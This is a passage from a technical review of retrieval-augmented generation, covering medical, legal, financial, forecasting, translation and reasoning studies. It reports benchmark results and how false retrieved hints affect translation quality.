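3. A filter reads the top 256 passages and discards those that seem to lack useful evidence.
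4. The model answers the original question again with up to 32 of the remaining passages. If none remain, it answers without any.

The filter is a Llama-3.1-8B model that the researchers trained on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments. It scored 0.62 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while GPT-4o scored 0.44 without this training.

They tested nine models on 2,374 new questions from five medical benchmarks. The table lists the models from weakest to strongest and shows how many percentage points accuracy changed with ordinary retrieval and with the enhanced pipeline.

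| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Enhanced pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

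Ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models. The enhanced pipeline was more accurate than ordinary retrieval for all nine, and more accurate than using no retrieval for all but the two strongest. This is roughly what the break-even calculation predicts.

Many of the differences are small. GPT-5.4's 2.6-point loss is probably real, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 3.9 points. With the enhanced pipeline, GPT-5.4's interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.3, so that difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o's gain of 0.5 points could also be due to chance.

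With ordinary retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B gained 9.2 points on MedMCQA, where many questions are short and ask for a fact, but lost 3.6 points on MedQA, where many describe a patient at length. Rewriting the query without using the filter turned the MedQA loss into a gain of 5.8 points but added only one more point on MedMCQA. Long patient descriptions therefore seem to make poor search queries, and much of the benefit of rewriting comes from replacing them with medical reasoning.

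Results were similar on harder cases. The researchers tested four models on 1,278 clinical cases from JAMA's medical journals, each with four possible answers. Ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of all four models, though only GPT-5.4's loss of 5.0 points was clearly larger than chance would explain. The enhanced pipeline raised accuracy by 5.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.5 for Llama-3.1-70B and 2.0 for GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower than it did without retrieval.

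The two Llama models also suggested diagnoses for 2,019 real dermatology consultations, which were not public and had no answer options. The smaller model's first suggestion matched a recorded diagnosis 8.2 points more often with ordinary retrieval and 10.5 points more often with the enhanced pipeline. The larger model gained 5.3 points with the enhanced pipeline and almost nothing with ordinary retrieval.

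The pipeline still made serious mistakes. In a child's case, the model's first answer favored infection with parvovirus B19, so the pipeline searched for evidence about that infection and never found evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne disease. In a sample of the JAMA cases, 36.3% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant. Dermatologists reviewed the smaller model's suggestions for 40 of the consultations. They found that it missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six consultations with the enhanced pipeline, and in the same number with ordinary retrieval and with no retrieval.

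The benchmarks also rarely test the situations in which retrieval should help most. Exam questions and published cases mainly test established medicine, much of which a strong model has already learned. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks seldom cover new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's earlier records. GPT-5.2's large gain from case reports in *When Cases Get Rare* suggests that strong models still benefit when the evidence is specialized enough. The study also did not test agentic search, which might do better.

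### Why medical studies disagree

Two studies found different effects of retrieval on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, although its accuracy without documents was about the same in both. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,000 MedQA questions in *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*. With passages from 18 medical textbooks, its accuracy fell 3.9 percentage points, from 89.5% to 85.6%. (The paper's figure of 4.36% is the relative change.) The accuracy of the other two models they tested, o3-mini-high and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, did not change significantly.

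In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 449 practice questions for the US cardiology board exam. Retrieval improved the accuracy of all 14 models, and nine of the gains were statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.1%, though this gain could be due to chance.

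Differences in the documents and search methods probably explain much of the contrast. He and colleagues used general textbooks for medical students, which a strong model is likely to have learned well. Their search relied mostly on shared keywords and had no reranker, though it still found 88% of the relevant passages in a check on 50 questions. Tarabanis and colleagues used 123 cardiology guidelines and textbooks, and each model rewrote the question before searching. They acknowledge that some of the gains may therefore come from how well a model wrote its queries.

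DeepSeek-R1 may also have reasoned less when it had passages to read. Its median response time on the MedQA questions fell from 26.5 to 12.5 seconds with retrieval. This is only a possible explanation, because He and colleagues didn't measure the length of its reasoning, and the two versions ran through different software. If so, retrieval can reduce some of the reasoning that makes a reasoning model accurate.

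In the cardiology study, the models that did worst without retrieval gained the most from it. Llama 3.1 8B rose by 32.6 points to 57.5%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku by 23.6 points to 72.6%. Llama's gain overstates the value of the added knowledge, because without retrieval the model tended to choose answer A whatever the question, and retrieval also stopped this. Stronger models could also gain a lot, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.6% to 86.0%.

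Other results also vary by specialty. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two of three models on questions about antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. But in *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input*, retrieval from 32 Japanese radiotherapy textbooks and guidelines raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a Japanese exam for medical physicists from 77.0% to 84.6%. Specialist texts in Japanese are presumably less common in training data than general medical texts in English, so GPT-4o had more to gain from retrieving them.

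### Simple and complex questions about HIV

Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) compared simple and complex questions in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*. They gave excerpts from US, European and World Health Organization HIV guidelines to Llama 3.1-8B and the medical model MedGemma-27B. GPT-4o scored their answers from 0 to 5 by comparing them with expert answers.

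Overall, retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores for understanding the question, reasoning and medical knowledge. The researchers then removed the questions for which a model had stated that the guidelines lacked the necessary information. On the remaining questions, the effect of retrieval varied by question type and model.

| Type of question (number before removal) | Llama 3.1-8B | MedGemma-27B |
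|---|---|---|
| Basic facts (11) | Worse with retrieval | Worse with retrieval |
| Standard questions about a patient (10) | Better | Better |
| Complex cases (21) | Better | Worse |

The losses on basic facts probably occurred because the guidelines cover HIV treatment and may not explain simple biology. When asked which cells the virus mainly infects, a model with retrieval described the guideline excerpts instead of answering. Both models could probably have answered most such questions without retrieval. MedGemma scored higher than Llama without retrieval, which may be why retrieval improved its answers on fewer types of question.

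Removing questions also changed what the test measured. A deployed system will also get questions its documents don't cover, so the slight overall decline is a better guide to how this system would perform in practice. The results after removal better show the effect of retrieval when the search finds something relevant. But they are tentative, because the models themselves classified questions as covered or not covered by the guidelines, and some groups had only about ten questions even before the removal.

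### Contrast dye and similar past cases

Retrieval worked much better in the study of contrast dye. Wada and colleagues built a collection of documents for this one task and tested it with Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They wrote 100 fictional cases, and a radiologist ranked answers from five systems without knowing which was which. Retrieval improved Llama's average rank from 4.80 to 3.54, where 1 is best.

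The radiologist found "hallucinations", mainly wrong doses and wrong advice about who should not have the dye, in 8% of Llama's answers without retrieval and none with it. Retrieval improved 54% of the answers markedly and another 33% slightly. For a patient with suspected gallstones, for instance, the model had recommended a CT scan with dye. With retrieval, it recommended an ultrasound first, which avoids the dye.

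The document collection closely matched the questions, and the small model had much room to improve. Three larger commercial models made none of these dangerous errors even without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval. The study is good evidence that retrieval can make a small private model safer, but it doesn't test whether the same documents would help a stronger one. Although the study found no hallucinations in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Unlike the fictional cases, real patients' records are often incomplete.

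Some systems retrieve similar past cases instead of guidelines. Yuan and colleagues tested seven open models on 1,268 descriptions of seizures, asking them to estimate where in the brain each seizure began. Their main method gave the model three similar cases with known answers and shuffled the order of the brain regions in the prompt. It scored higher than the same approach without these two changes for six of the seven models, but only one improvement passed the stricter of their two statistical tests.

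Near-copies can make this kind of retrieval look better than it is, because a hospital's new patients won't usually have a near-copy in the files. A simple program that looked up the most similar past cases, with no language model, scored 55.7 out of 100 on the seizure test. Its score fell to 49.0 when the researchers stopped it from looking up cases from the same publication as the case it was judging.

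### Legal opinions and financial rules

Legal questions also require working out which rules apply before looking them up. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, had models write full legal opinions on 81 practice cases for the German state law exam. The description of a case mentions about four legal provisions on average, while the model solution cites about 52, so a search based on the description has little information about which provisions apply. Even when it returned 50 passages, the best search found only 23.9% of the provisions.

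Retrieval raised the opinions' scores by at most 4.1 points out of 100 across eight search methods and seven models, and three of the models did not improve significantly with any method. Zubaer and colleagues then gave the models the laws that the solutions cited, which supplied 91% of the provisions, but scores rose by only 2 to 6 points. Without retrieval, the scores of 32 models ranged from 4.8 to 76.4, so the choice of model mattered far more than having the text of the law.

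The models that could recite more statutes from memory also wrote much better opinions (a correlation of 0.92). A more capable model may simply be better at both, so this doesn't prove that learning the statutes improved the writing. But when the tests supplied the right laws, most of the remaining difficulty must have been in spotting the issues, applying the law to the facts and writing the argument. Language models graded the opinions, so small differences in the scores should be read with some caution.

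Retrieval may help more when a legal question has a short answer and the model is less accurate without retrieval. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* tested a model that already answered most questions correctly and found no significant gain. It contrasts this result with a Polish test by Karp and colleagues, in which models scored between the mid-60s and high 70s without documents and gained substantially with them.

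In finance, an automatic score can understate the benefit of retrieval. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models with and without retrieval on questions about financial regulations. Retrieval raised the score only from 0.657 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.662 to 0.673 for Teuken. But when the researchers read the answers produced without retrieval, they found plausible prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing.

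The score favored vague answers because one of its parts measures how often an answer contradicts the regulations, and a general answer that states no specific rule makes few claims that could contradict them. Measured contradiction was therefore lower without retrieval (0.081 for Qwen2.5) than with it (0.189). For a compliance officer, the main benefit of retrieval was being able to trace an answer to a particular provision, which had little effect on the overall score.

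### Estimating a number

Some decisions depend on a number that no page states. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate statistics about personality, health and jobs, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers chose statistics that published sources do not give directly and calculated the true values from raw data. For each estimate, models also had to give a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. Without search, the ranges contained it only 9–44% of the time.

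In a smaller experiment, Hobor and colleagues let models search the web up to five times per question and compared the errors with and without search. Search gave the better estimate in only 39.8% of the comparisons (p = 0.009). The effect differed by model:

| Model | Effect of web search on the typical error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but possibly by chance (p = 0.21) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No significant change |
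| Gemini 3 Pro | Rose by 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rose by 140% |

A hypothetical case shows how the same page could help one model and harm another. Suppose that 12% of people in a country are extremely conscientious, and a search finds a page saying that 25% are "highly conscientious", a looser definition. If a model that would have guessed 15% answers 25% instead, its error rises from 3 percentage points to 13. The same change reduces the error of a model that would have guessed 40% from 28 points to 13. Search did worst on topics where a published figure might easily describe a different group or use a different definition. It won 25% of the comparisons on detailed US health statistics and 38% on personality, compared with 44% on jobs and 47% on health statistics for whole countries.

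Hobor and colleagues conclude that search harms models that are already accurate and modestly helps weaker ones, but their results only partly support this. In the main experiment, at the same reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet's median error was 79.6% of the true value and GPT-5.2's was 70.6%, so Claude hardly counts as an accurate model that search made worse. Those figures come from a larger set of questions and use a different measure of error, which may explain the conflict.

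The experiment is also too small to be conclusive, and the researchers call it preliminary. It used 25 questions from each of four datasets, and GPT-5.2's result is based on 32 questions. The methods section lists six models with search, but the results and limitations refer to four.

### Forecasting events

Forecasts also call for a number, usually a probability, but here retrieval has mostly helped. *Hindcast* (2026) tested nine models on past questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The models could search an archive limited to what was available when they had to make the forecast. The study measured error with the Brier score. For a forecast probability $p$ and an outcome $o$ of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, this is

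$$(p - o)^2$$

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Retrieval lowered the error of eight of the nine models. The largest relative reduction was for Qwen3-32B, from 0.234 to 0.179. Where the archive covered a question well, the typical model's accuracy rose by 14 points. Where it had nothing useful, accuracy changed little.

In *WorldReasoner* (2026), search limited to pages published before the event raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. Accuracy reached 88.8% with live web access, but that figure is a poor guide to real forecasting because the live web may contain reports of what happened. The date limit matters in any such test, because even one article published after the event can reveal the outcome.

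Forecasts and population statistics probably differ here because recent news often contains facts the model could not have learned, such as a delayed film release or a new poll. Many of the population statistics came from older surveys, and searching for them turned up little new information beyond figures for other groups or definitions.

The effect of retrieval on forecasts also varies by subject. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compared forecasts with and without retrieval for 72 combinations of model and subject. Searching a news archive improved the score in 48 of them, and adding web search raised this to 60. Web search helped most with technology, health and culture, where many questions are about whether an announced event will happen on time and the best source may be a company's or regulator's own page. But every model did worse with retrieval on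 at least one subject, and the largest losses were in geopolitics.

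## Translation

Unlike a forecast, a translation seldom depends on news that the model could not have learned, because the text to translate is in the prompt and contains everything the translation has to express. Retrieval can only help the model find the right words in the other language. If the model adds facts from a retrieved passage, the translation gets worse even if those facts are true.

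A translation system can retrieve several kinds of help:

| Retrieved text | What it adds | How it enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sentences with their translations | Wording that earlier translators chose | As worked examples before the new sentence |
| Glossary terms | The term that a client or field prefers | As a list of term pairs |
| Idiom meanings | The sense of a phrase that the separate words don't give | As a hint that the phrase means such and such |
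| Names | The established name of a book, film or place | As name pairs next to the source text |
| Background | Context that the text leaves out, such as whether "the minister" is a woman | As a short description or passage |

A glossary often records which of several acceptable translations readers prefer. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, give the example of a "pull request", a programmer's proposal to change shared code. Spanish-speaking developers use the English term, but a general translation system may write *solicitud de extracción*. Both are understandable, and nothing in the source text indicates which one the readers use.

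### Translation memories and near matches

Professional translators have long used translation memories, which are databases of sentences paired with their earlier translations. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Neural Machine Translation with Monolingual Data*, Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2025) tested how much these databases help a dedicated translation model, which is smaller than a general language model. They used 16 collections of text from fields such as news, medicine and software. Along with each sentence to translate, the model received the translation of one similar sentence.

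BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. With the same model, retrieval raised the average BLEU score from 48.0 to 51.3 for English to French and from 38.2 to 41.9 for German to English. The search found a match for only about half of the sentences, so the gain on those sentences was probably larger. Scores on COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality, rose less, from 87.1 to 87.5 for English to French and from 79.8 to 81.7 for German to English. Some of the BLEU gain may therefore come from matching the earlier translators' wording rather than conveying the meaning better.

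Translation memories usually rank sentences by how few words someone would have to change to turn one into the other. For sentences $y$ and $\tilde{y}$, with $\Delta$ the number of words to insert, delete or replace, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta(y, \tilde{y})}{\max(|y|, |\tilde{y}|)}$$

Suppose the new sentence is "The tenant must pay the deposit within 14 days" and the memory contains "The tenant must pay the rent within 30 days". Only two of the nine words differ, so the similarity is 78%. The stored French translation is *Le locataire doit payer le loyer dans les 30 jours*. Most of it can be reused, but *loyer* (rent) and *30* must change. A model that copies either of them will produce fluent French with the wrong payment or the wrong deadline. The same risk arises with last year's financial statement. Bouthors and colleagues measured overall quality and did not count such copied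 words, and BLEU would lower the score only slightly for one of them because the rest of the sentence still matches.

A close match in one language can also be a poor match in the other. In the German tests, the search compared the German sentences. The English translations it returned were on average only 21.9% similar to the correct translation, while the closest ones in the memory were 53.4% similar. Bouthors and colleagues attribute this gap to stored translations that don't line up with their originals and to differences in grammar, such as German's many word endings. Searching the English side directly, with an encoder trained on both languages, raised the similarity to 34.5% but raised the BLEU score only from 41.9 to 42.0. Using the closest sentences in the memory raised the score only to 44.7, and a real system could not identify those sentences without knowing the correct translation.

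### Glossaries

In 2026 the Conference on Machine Translation held its fourth competition on terminology (WMT, 2026). In the main track, entrants translated documents of about 2,000 words from English to Polish and from Spanish to Basque, once with no glossary, once with a glossary of the right technical terms, and once with a glossary of ordinary words drawn at random from the text. The random glossary helps to separate the effect of the technical terms from the effect of having any hints at all. In a second track, systems had to work out the terms from sample sentences and their translations.

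Liao and Melero, who entered the main track, list the eight of 22 entries that followed the glossary best. With the right glossary, these entries used the required terms 93.4–95.7% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the human translation. For Polish, five of the eight scored higher than the human translation, so a slightly higher score doesn't mean a better translation. The list omits the runs without a glossary, so it doesn't show the gain from retrieval.

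Their training experiments show more about when a glossary helps. When an earlier version of their model translated medical examples without a glossary, it used every required term in 47.5% of them, so a glossary could not have improved its terminology there. They then trained new versions on the same number of examples but varied how many came from this easy group. On the 2025 competition's test, a version trained only on easy examples used the right term 78.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one trained only on examples that the earlier version had gotten wrong. Apparently a model learns to use a glossary mainly from examples it would otherwise get wrong.

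Their 2026 system still had two problems. It split each document into parts of about 500 words and gave the model only the glossary entries for terms found in each part. If a word ending kept the lookup from recognizing a term, the model did not get that entry. The glossary could also force clumsy sentences. It listed *klapa bagażnika* as the translation of both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" became the Polish for "both the boot lid and the boot lid". A version that replaced one of the two with another word, which the glossary did not allow, received a higher automatic quality score.

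Small models follow glossaries much less reliably. In *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025), two models with 4 billion parameters used about 40–55% of the technical terms in a glossary but 77–96% of the random ordinary words, most of which they would probably have translated the same way without help. Their general quality scores were slightly higher with no glossary.

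Training can make up for a model's small size. Gebeşçe, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, built a test from 3,300 pairs of English and Turkish scientific sentences, with 10,157 term pairs checked by experts. One task was to correct translations using a glossary. A specially trained model with 4 billion weights beat GPT-5.2 on this task, according to GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), though models still followed the experts' terms far less well than human experts did.

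### Names

Translating names resembles the cases in earlier sections where the model lacks a fact, because someone can know a language well without knowing what title a publisher gave a book. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Italian question "Qual è la trama de Il Giovane Holden?" A literal translation asks for the plot of "The Young Holden", but the book's English title is *The Catcher in the Rye*. Its French title is *L'Attrape-cœurs*.

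Their system looks up names in Wikidata, which stores them in many languages. It finds the entries by vector search and makes each entry's vector from a name and a short description. The description helps to tell apart entries with the same name, and the researchers trained the encoder on such pairs. The system then adds the names it found to the end of the source text $w_1, \dots, w_n$:

$$\langle w_1, \dots, w_n, \text{[KG]}, \text{name}_1^{s} \to \text{name}_1^{t}, \dots, \text{name}_k^{s} \to \text{name}_k^{t} \rangle$$

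Here $s$ is the source language, $t$ is the target language, and [KG] marks where the names begin. A second method also passes the entries' vectors directly to the translation model.

Conia and colleagues report relative improvements of 129% over NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, and 62% over GPT-4. An improvement of 129% would raise a score of 20 to about 46. Neither figure isolates the effect of retrieval, because the system was also specially trained and GPT-4 is a different model. The researchers also chose names whose translations differ greatly from the English, so the gain on ordinary text would be smaller.

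Later work used general language models without such training. *Wikidata-Driven Entity-Aware Translation* (Xu, 2025) reports that names from Wikidata raised the accuracy of translated names by up to 63 percentage points, while overall quality stayed high. One version received the correct Wikidata entries and another had to find them with a separate tool, so the largest gain may not have involved a real search. Shi, Basil and colleagues (2025) also got good results with names from another database, BabelNet.

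A translation system can score well on overall quality and still get names wrong. A system described in *VerbaNexAI at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Peña Gnecco, Martinez Santos and Puertas, 2025), which learned names in training instead of retrieving them, scored 87.09 on COMET for English to Spanish but only 24.62 out of 100 on names. A developer who looked only at COMET would see little reason to add retrieval.

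### The idiom study

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Cracks*, tested how incorrect retrieved information affects translation. They used idioms, whose meaning fits in a short hint that a researcher can alter without changing the rest of the prompt. The study used 200 sentences for each of ten language pairs. Eight pairs were into English, from Hindi, Persian, Finnish, Japanese, French, Korean, Russian and German, and two were from English into Persian and German.

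Each model translated the sentences under six conditions. The examples below use the Finnish idiom *kankkulan kaivoon*, which means "down the drain". The scores are on a fidelity scale from 0 to 3, averaged over the ten language pairs.

| Hint | Example | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct meaning | "down the drain" | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
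| Correct meaning, words out of order | "drain the down" | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal translation | "to Kankkula's well" | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Literal translation with a noun changed | "to Kankkula's house" | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite meaning | "to good use" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A translation scores 3 if it fully conveys the idiom's meaning, 2 if it partly conveys it, 1 if it misses the meaning (for example, by being literal), and 0 if it contradicts the meaning. Opposite hints therefore look somewhat worse on this scale than other false hints, because a model that adopts an unrelated meaning should still get 1.

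GPT-4o-mini rated each translation 20 times, and the researchers kept the most common rating. For three of the language pairs, these ratings correlated with human linguists' ratings at 0.78–0.92, compared with 0.32–0.57 for COMET. COMET scores also failed to reflect the damage from false hints. Qwen2.5-7B's average score was slightly higher when the hint gave the opposite meaning (66.4) than when there was no hint (65.3).

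The second measure, the context adoption rate, is the share of translations that include something from the hint that the same model left out when translating without one. A high rate is good only when the hint is correct. On French, Qwen2.5-7B adopted the hint's meaning in 67% of cases when given the correct meaning and 68% when given the opposite one. The automatic judge agreed with a human in 82% of 200 checked cases. Most of its errors were missed adoptions, so the true rates are probably higher.

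### How often a hint has to be right

Sun and colleagues made these errors on purpose, so the study measures how easily a false hint misleads a model, not how often a real search returns one. They expect real searches to fail by matching only part of a phrase, or by finding a literal translation when no page explains the idiom. Literal hints hardly changed the Qwen models' scores, but they lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the three languages tested. Real searches presumably seldom return a meaning opposite to the correct one.

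The results can still indicate how reliable a search would have to be. Let $N$ be the score with no hint, $C$ the score with the correct meaning and $O$ the score with the opposite meaning. If every hint is either correct or opposite, hints raise the average score when the share of correct ones is above

$$\frac{N - O}{C - O}$$

| Model and language | No hint | Correct | Opposite | Share of correct hints needed |
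|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ten pairs | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B, ten pairs | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, ten pairs | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Hindi to English | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, French to English | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 80% |

A search that is right only a third of the time would help the weakest model, even if its errors were the worst kind of false hint. Claude already translated most French idioms well, so a correct meaning could raise its score only a little, while a false one could lower it a lot. On Japanese, the correct meaning didn't help Claude, which scored 2.1 with it and 2.2 without it. These estimates of how often a search must be right assume that each point on the scale matters equally, so someone who considers a reversed meaning much worse than a clumsy literal one would want a more reliable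 search.

The study also included the same test on technical terms from an earlier WMT competition. For Chinese to English, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.5 with no hint, 2.6 with the correct meaning and 0.7 with the opposite meaning, so the pattern extends beyond idioms.

### "J'ai la chair de poule"

Reasoning made false hints more harmful. With the opposite meaning, Qwen3-8B lost 1.1 points when it reasoned first and 0.6 when it didn't.

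In one example, the French sentence was "J'ai la chair de poule, Andie." The idiom means "I have goosebumps", but the prompt contained a hint that it means "to feel indifferent". In its reasoning, the model wrote that the hint conflicted with the actual meaning, but that the user had instructed it to use the hint. It translated the sentence as "I feel indifferent, Andie."

Sun and colleagues describe this as rationalizing a false hint instead of correcting it. But the model had detected the error and gave the user's request as its reason for following the hint anyway. The prompt labelled the text as a hint from the user, and a person might also defer to a client who insisted on an odd translation. Some of the extra loss may therefore come from obedience. Warning the model of possible errors might reduce that loss, as it did in the general tests of conflict with learned knowledge, but the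 study did not try this.

The researchers also examined attention, which determines how much each word in the prompt affects the next word the model writes. During translation, attention shifted from the idiom to the hint whether or not the hint was correct. This fits the high adoption rates, although the shift alone doesn't prove that the hint caused the wording.

They measured confidence by entropy, averaged over the words that translated the idiom. For one word, it is

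$$H = -\sum_w p(w) \log p(w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability that the model gives to word $w$. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability goes to one word. For Qwen2.5-7B it was lower with the opposite meaning than with no hint, so the model was more confident while its translations were worse. A hint practically supplies the wording, true or false, which may be why. A system could not catch these errors by checking whether the model was unsure.

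### Languages with little training text

Models have seen fewer idioms in languages such as Hindi and Persian, so a correct hint helps more. It raised Claude's score by 1.0 point for Hindi and 0.3 for French. But models also relied more on the hints in these languages. When the hint was a literal translation with a changed noun, Qwen2.5-7B adopted it 80% of the time for Hindi and 61% for French. When the hint gave the opposite meaning, the rates were closer, at 74% and 68%. Hindi translations then scored only 0.3, meaning that most contradicted the original.

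Search may also work less well where little text exists. Conia (2025), an overview of a later competition on names, lists retrieval for poorly documented names as an open research problem.

### Remedies and their cost

Sun and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-7B less dependent on false hints. One method, CK-PLUG, needs no training. For each word, it compares the model's entropy with and without the hint. If the hint makes the model more certain, CK-PLUG mixes the probabilities with and without the hint equally. Otherwise, it ignores the hint.

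The other methods trained the model on correct translations. One set of training examples had no hints, to control for the benefit of practice alone. A second had equal numbers of examples with correct hints, opposite hints and no hints. Another set had opposite hints in two-thirds of its examples and no hints in the rest. The table gives the fidelity scores.

| Remedy | French, correct hint | French, opposite hint | Hindi, correct hint | Hindi, opposite hint |
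|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| CK-PLUG | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Training without hints | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Training with correct and opposite hints | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Training with opposite hints only | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Every remedy that made the model much more resistant to opposite hints also lowered its score with correct ones. CK-PLUG did especially badly with correct hints in Hindi. Sun and colleagues explain that the model was often confident in a wrong translation, and a correct hint made it less certain, so the method discarded the hint.

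Here too, whether a remedy raises the average score depends on how often the search returns opposite hints. For Hindi, training with only opposite hints gains 0.5 points when the hint is opposite and loses 0.4 when it is correct, so it would raise the average only if more than 44% of the hints were opposite. Training with both kinds of hint gains 0.4 points and loses 0.1, which lowers the threshold to 20%. For French, the thresholds are 21% and 17%. A developer with a good idiom dictionary, where few entries would give the opposite meaning, would get better translations from the original model.

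## Reasoning and programming problems

An idiom's meaning fits in a short hint, but the answer to a mathematics problem usually has to come from steps that no page contains. One test question asks for the probability that Michael gets at least two 1s when rolling three dice. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) report that a simple search returned a passage about Michael rolling two dice and the distribution of their sum. That passage has the right name and the right objects, but it doesn't help with the working:

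$$3\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2\tfrac{5}{6} + \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^3 = \tfrac{16}{216} = \tfrac{2}{27}$$

A solved problem about the chance that at least two of three machines break down would be more useful, because it has the same structure as the question, although the two share almost no words. The statement of a theorem can also help if the model failed to recall it. In programming, a model can't deduce the function names in an unfamiliar library, so it needs the documentation.

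### Searching for a shared method

*BRIGHT* (2024), by Su, Yen and colleagues, tests how well search systems find relevant documents for 1,384 questions. For mathematics, a document counts as relevant if it uses or states the theorem that the solution needs, and for programming contests, if it uses the same algorithm or data structure as the solution. For tasks in Pony, a rare programming language, the relevant documents are the parts of the language manual that explain the syntax needed. The remaining questions come from Stack Exchange forums, where a page counts as relevant if a good answer linked to it and annotators agreed it was helpful.

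Search systems did badly here. The best scored 22.5 out of 100, and one that scored 59.0 on a standard collection of search tests scored only 18.3. Keyword search scored 14.5 when given the question and 27.0 when given GPT-4's reasoning about the question. For finding theorem statements, the score rose from 4.9 to 20.8, probably because the reasoning often includes the theorem's name. But it fell from 6.2 to 3.9 on olympiad problems, where spotting the right technique is much of the difficulty.

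Su and colleagues also tested whether the documents improved the answers of GPT-4o (August 2024). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Problems and documents | No document | Random document | Retrieved | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem problems, with solved problems | 76.3 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 79.3 |
| Theorem problems, with theorem statements | 82.1 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
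| Olympiad problems, with solved problems | 36.6 | 37.4 | 36.1 | 37.2 |

Retrieval made almost no difference. Providing the ideal theorem statements added 7.6 points, but a random document added 2.9 on the same 76 questions, so some of that gain may be noise. On olympiad problems, even the ideal documents hardly helped. Either two problems that use the same technique can still be too different for one to help solve the other, or the hard part is applying the technique.

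On the forum questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.7 without documents, 79.6 with the best search and 81.8 with the ideal pages. Claude graded these answers itself, so the small differences deserve some caution.

For *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck the forum part of BRIGHT. The experts found that many passages labelled relevant were only weakly related to the question, so the original scores may understate how well search works. Search models trained for such questions now reach 33.8 on the original test.

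Better search also matters less when the model can search again. After one round of searching, GPT-5 mini's answers averaged 3.95 out of 5 with the best search system and 3.67 with keyword search. After three rounds, they averaged 4.31 and 4.12. The study didn't include a run without retrieval, so its scores don't measure how much retrieval helped. In one case, the agent searched for information about Gazebo, a robot simulator, for thirteen rounds without finding either of the documents it needed, and wrongly concluded that a plugin was out of date.

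### A compact store of web text

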